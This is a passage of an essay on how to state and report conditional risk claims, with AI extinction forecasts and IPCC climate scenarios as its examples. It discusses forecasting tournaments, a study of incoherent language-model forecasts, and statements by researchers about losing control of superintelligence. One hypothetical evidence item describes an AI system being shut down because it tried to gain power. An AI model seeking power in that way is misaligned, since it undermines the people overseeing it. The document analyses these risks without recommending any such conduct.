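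Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. They gave 15 language models 60 days of a company's share returns and asked about the next day's. In one example, a model gave two ranges that don't overlap probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the two ranges combined a probability of 0.8167. A bettor could use this to make about 1.1 cents per dollar. Average guaranteed profits ran from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

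More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Coherence might therefore help us judge forecasts that nobody can score yet. But this result comes from one kind of question, and models that are better overall may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar's other experiments are useful to anyone who designs such a test for people:

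- Questions that linked two companies or several days produced more incoherence. Risk claims are full of such links.
- Irrelevant remarks made matters worse, including a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%.
- When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost vanished. A survey that asks for P(X), P(Y|X) and P(X and Y) on one page may therefore measure only whether people can multiply. It is better to ask on different days.

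Andrews and Sarkar also ran the test on forecasts of share returns two, five and ten years ahead, conditional on the company surviving. Guaranteed profits were between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar. They could tell that these forecasts were inconsistent without waiting ten years or finding out which companies survived.

### What a good track record shows

The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to connect short-range accuracy with long-range risk. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part worked in teams and could earn money by persuading others. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Few people changed their minds. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, in an overview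 written with the Institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Because nobody could score forecasts for 2100, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.24%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This counts only weakly against the worried group's forecasts, because superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known, and because predicting a group's opinion is a different skill from estimating the risk.

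Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

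Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. One likely reason is that the most and least worried participants largely agreed about the near future. Suppose the invented forecaster has a rival who makes the same predictions up to 2030 and agrees that X has a probability of 0.30, but puts the risk given growth at 0.04 instead of 0.40. Their scores will be identical whatever happens by 2030, so short-range accuracy can't favour either of them until they disagree about something whose outcome becomes known.

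Someone's record on AI trends still helps us judge whether to trust their P(X) or revise it. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The table gives the respondents' median estimates of extinction risk, taken from Hadshar's overview. The wording of the two questions differed slightly.

| | AI extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 |
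|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

Suppose the superforecasters, having underestimated AI so badly, decided that AGI by 2070 was certain. If they kept their conditional estimate, their overall risk would rise from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' would rise to 6% on the same assumption. The experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most of their disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be, and benchmark results aren't direct evidence about that.

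More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would count against the superforecasters' view of timing. It would also mean that the condition in their 1% conditional estimate had come true four decades early.

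## Reporting a conditional risk claim

Most people who hear about the forecaster's 40% will never see her table. She should publish enough of its entries for them to work out the rest, and nine are sufficient.

| Entry | The forecaster's answer | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition, with dates | METR's 50% time horizon doubles at least every seven months on average, from January 2027 to the end of 2031 | Two readers could otherwise have different conditions in mind |
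| The outcome, with a date | AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2040 | A later deadline or a milder outcome would raise the number |
| The human response | Effective new measures are as likely as not. The risk is 10% with them and 70% without | Critics may otherwise take 40% for the no-response risk |
| The reading of "if" | Someone learns that growth has continued | If somebody *makes* growth continue, the risk is 28% |
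| Risk if the condition holds | 40% | This is the claim itself |
| Probability of the condition | 30% | Readers who have to guess may guess far too high |
| Risk if the condition fails | 5% | Without it, the overall risk could be anything from 12% to 82% |
| Overall risk | 15.5% | Readers can check it against the other entries |
| Evidence that would change these | Whether, by the end of 2028, a developer has to shut down an expensive AI system because it tried to gain power | Readers will know when the old numbers have expired |

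The last entry should cover each probability separately. A shutdown would make growth seem more likely and more dangerous to her, and would also raise her estimate of the risk without growth from 5% to about 13%. If there is no shutdown, her estimate of the risk without growth falls to about 3%.

Nobody wants to read a table in the middle of an essay, so here is the same information in prose:

> If the length of software tasks that AI can do, as measured by METR, keeps doubling at least every seven months from 2027 to the end of 2031, I put the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI by the end of 2040 at 40%. This 40% is what I would believe if I learned that the trend had continued. It is the average of 10% if people take effective new measures and 70% if they don't, which I think are equally likely. I give the trend a 30% chance of continuing and put the risk at 5%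 if it doesn't, so my overall figure is 15.5%. I would raise that overall figure to 32% if a developer had to shut down an expensive AI system by the end of 2028 because it tried to gain power, and lower it to 10% otherwise.

If she has room for only a few words, "40% if AI keeps advancing this fast, 15.5% overall" keeps the most important part.

### Leaving out the probability of the condition

Authors often have good reason to leave the sixth entry blank. Someone who has spent years studying how very capable AI systems might behave may know little about chip supply or politics. Can she publish her 40% estimate without saying how likely growth is to continue?

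Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether to give probabilities for emissions scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It gave none of them a probability and called its main illustrative scenarios "equally sound". Climate modellers could estimate the warming under each scenario, so readers got conditional estimates without P(X), the probability of the scenario itself.

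The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that we have to assess how likely warming is before we can combat it. As the IPCC (2007) later summarised this view, decision-makers who don't get probabilities from experts will inevitably make up their own, without the experts' techniques for controlling bias. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, took the opposite view, that researchers should study all the potential outcomes without trying to guess which is most likely.

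Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios, later gave fuller reasons with three co-authors in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They argue that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know or can't agree on the right models, the probabilities to put into them, or the values for ranking the results. The economic and social forces behind emissions also depend on one another and may change, so statistics from the last century are a poor guide to this one. Lempert and colleagues also worry that officials tend to trust whichever experts' published probabilities suit existing policies, and to treat rough judgements as measured facts.

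People can also change their behaviour because of a forecast. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this problem largely intractable and suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. The problem also applies to AI, since a convincing warning about continued growth might lead governments to stop that growth.

The later history of one scenario supports Schneider. RCP8.5, published in 2011, assumed a huge expansion of fossil fuels. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) places it at around the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policies, so it was a worst case even without such policies. But the energy modellers who built it and the climate scientists who used it communicated badly, and many people came to describe it as "business as usual", the most likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters (2020),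 in *Emissions*, asked people to stop describing it that way.

*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) disputed that the scenario had become unrealistic, arguing that total emissions so far were within 1% of it and that it was the best match for existing and announced policies until mid-century. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, accepted that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios but opposed assigning a single set of probabilities to scenarios, because they thought it would create a false sense of certainty. Flood defences take a long time to plan and can last more than 50 years, so a coastal town has to consider unlikely rises in sea level too.

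The scenario designers have since moved partway towards Schneider's position. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven scenarios intended to inform the next IPCC report. They judge the old high-end emissions levels implausible, partly because renewable energy has become cheaper. They still decline to give probabilities, but they tell readers a good deal about P(X) by requiring every scenario to have a "non-negligible likelihood" and saying that they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

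Both sides' reasons apply to AI, and Schneider's worry is, if anything, more pressing there. "If the trend continues" already sounds like business as usual. Climate scientists also published several scenarios side by side, so readers could see that there were alternatives, whereas a warning about AI usually has only one "if" clause.

The case for withholding P(X) because it is too subjective is weaker for AI than for climate. Climate scientists' conditional estimates rest on well-tested physics. For the new medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues report a median warming of 2.8°C by 2100 and a 90% range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C, from 841 runs of a climate model. The AI forecaster has no comparable model to run. Her 40% for catastrophe given X is at least as much a matter of judgement as her 30% for X, so an author willing to publish the conditional estimate can't easily call P(X) too speculative.

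An author may reasonably withhold P(X) if she has no considered view of it, or if she is writing for the people who will decide whether X happens. She should then tell readers that she has left it open, avoid calling X "the current path", and give the risk if X does not happen. But if she thinks X has a 2% chance, saying nothing would mislead readers, and she should at least tell them that she thinks it very unlikely. Withholding P(X) is also pointless if she publishes the risk given X, the risk given not-X, and the overall risk, because readers can calculate P(X) from those.

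Lempert and colleagues offer another way to avoid a contested probability. They start with a policy and ask how likely a bad scenario would have to be before a different policy became better. On the forecaster's numbers, the overall risk is 5% plus 35 percentage points multiplied by P(X), the probability that growth continues. A government that would pay for new safety measures if the overall risk exceeded 10% should therefore pay if it thinks P(X) is more than one in seven. One minister might put P(X) at 20% and another at 70%, but both would support paying for the measures.

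### Which number serves which reader

Cappelen and colleagues point out that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given each strategy more than the unconditional probability, which includes a guess about which strategy they will choose. Readers who aren't choosing a strategy need a different number.

| Reader | What the reader needs | The forecaster's figure |
|---|---|---|
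| A member of the public, or an insurer selling cover until 2040 | The overall risk | 15.5% |
| An agency planning for the case where growth continues | The risk on learning that growth has continued | 40% |
| A government deciding whether to intervene | The risk under each policy | 28% if it guarantees growth, 15.5% if it does nothing, 5% if it prevents growth |
| A legislator who asks what happens if growth continues and nobody takes new measures | The no-response risk | 70% |

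No insurer could pay claims after human extinction, of course, but the same reasoning applies to smaller disasters.

Giving the overall figure to a policymaker can be dangerous. Suppose a minister reads that the risk is 15.5%, considers this tolerable, and drops a planned safety law. The figure is that low partly because the forecaster expects an effective response in half the futures where growth continues, and providing that response is partly the minister's job. If every government reasoned like this minister and no response came, the overall risk would be 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.035, or 24.5%, assuming the forecaster's other estimates stayed the same.

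### Two real statements

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post, in which Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself.

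The same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee and gave a conditional warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if we build it "without more robust alignment". He added that if this happens, "most people could die".

| Entry | Hubinger | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | None | People build superintelligence without more robust alignment. No date, and no test for "more robust" |
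| Outcome | AI kills all humans by about September 2036 | People permanently lose control of superintelligence, and then most people could die. No date |
| Human response | Left open | No big improvement in alignment. Otherwise left open |
| Reading of "if" | Not applicable | Left open |
| Risk if the condition holds | Not applicable | Christiano "expects" loss of control. No number for either step |
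| Probability of the condition | Not applicable | Left open |
| Risk if the condition fails | Not applicable | Left open |
| Overall risk | Above 10% | Left open |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | Left open | Left open |

A careful reporter could write the first statement as "Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans by about September 2036. Hubinger did not say how much of that risk depends on somebody building superintelligence, or how Hubinger assumed governments and companies would respond." The words "more than" need to stay because 11% and 60% are both consistent with Hubinger's claim.

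The second could become: "If people build superintelligence and its alignment is no more robust than today's, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, and thinks most people could then die. Christiano gave no date, no number for either step, and no estimate of how likely people are to build it in that state." The comparison with today is a guess at what "more robust" means, so the reporter should ask Christiano. The word "could" matters because Christiano expects the loss of control but calls the deaths only possible. "OpenAI board member expects most people to die" would therefore be a false headline.

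The entry in Christiano's column should stay blank until he fills it in, rather than be completed with estimates from the November interview. One of those estimates, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, has a different condition and a deadline, and it doesn't measure how robust alignment would be by then.

### Criticising a claim fairly

A critic should always quote the condition along with the number, and compare only numbers that are about the same thing. Axios lists Hubinger's estimate beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction and Dario Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". The percentages look similar, but Amodei's covers a vaguer outcome, and Axios gives no deadline for Hubinger's or Hinton's.

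Critics and supporters can both mistake an overall estimate for a conditional one. To show how a 10% risk sounds outside AI companies, Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger would take this as the risk *if* Boeing builds the aircraft. Hubinger's figure, however, also covers futures in which nobody builds anything much more dangerous than today's models. If those futures are safer, as Hubinger's remark about existing models suggests, the risk given superintelligence must be higher than the overall figure. The Boeing comparison may therefore understate how dangerous Hubinger thinks superintelligence would be.

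The opposite mistake is to treat a conditional as a forecast, then declare it refuted when its condition looks unlikely. In May 2026, after van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the old high-end scenario, President Donald Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*. The researchers had decided that the scenario's emissions were implausible, but they had not withdrawn any finding about what such emissions would do. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC's estimates of the risks at any given level of warming have risen.

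They also note that the new "High" scenario assumes governments roll back climate policies, which Trump's administration supports. By 2150 it leads to roughly the warming in the old RCP8.5 scenario. People who can help bring about a condition are badly placed to dismiss a warning on the grounds that the condition is unlikely.

Likewise, a critic who argues that AI progress will soon stall disputes the forecaster's 30%, not her 40%. The critic can still fairly complain if the forecaster lets people believe she expects growth to continue. Hausfather and Peters made that kind of complaint about the use of RCP8.5 without rejecting the climate science behind it.

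Supporters of a warning can make the same mistake when the condition fails. The new medium scenario has about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues credit climate policy and clean technology with only about 0.7°C of that difference, because the average scenario without new policies had about 3.5°C of warming, much less than RCP8.5. Likewise, if governments prevent continued AI growth, campaigners shouldn't claim to have removed a 40% risk when the overall risk was only 15.5%.
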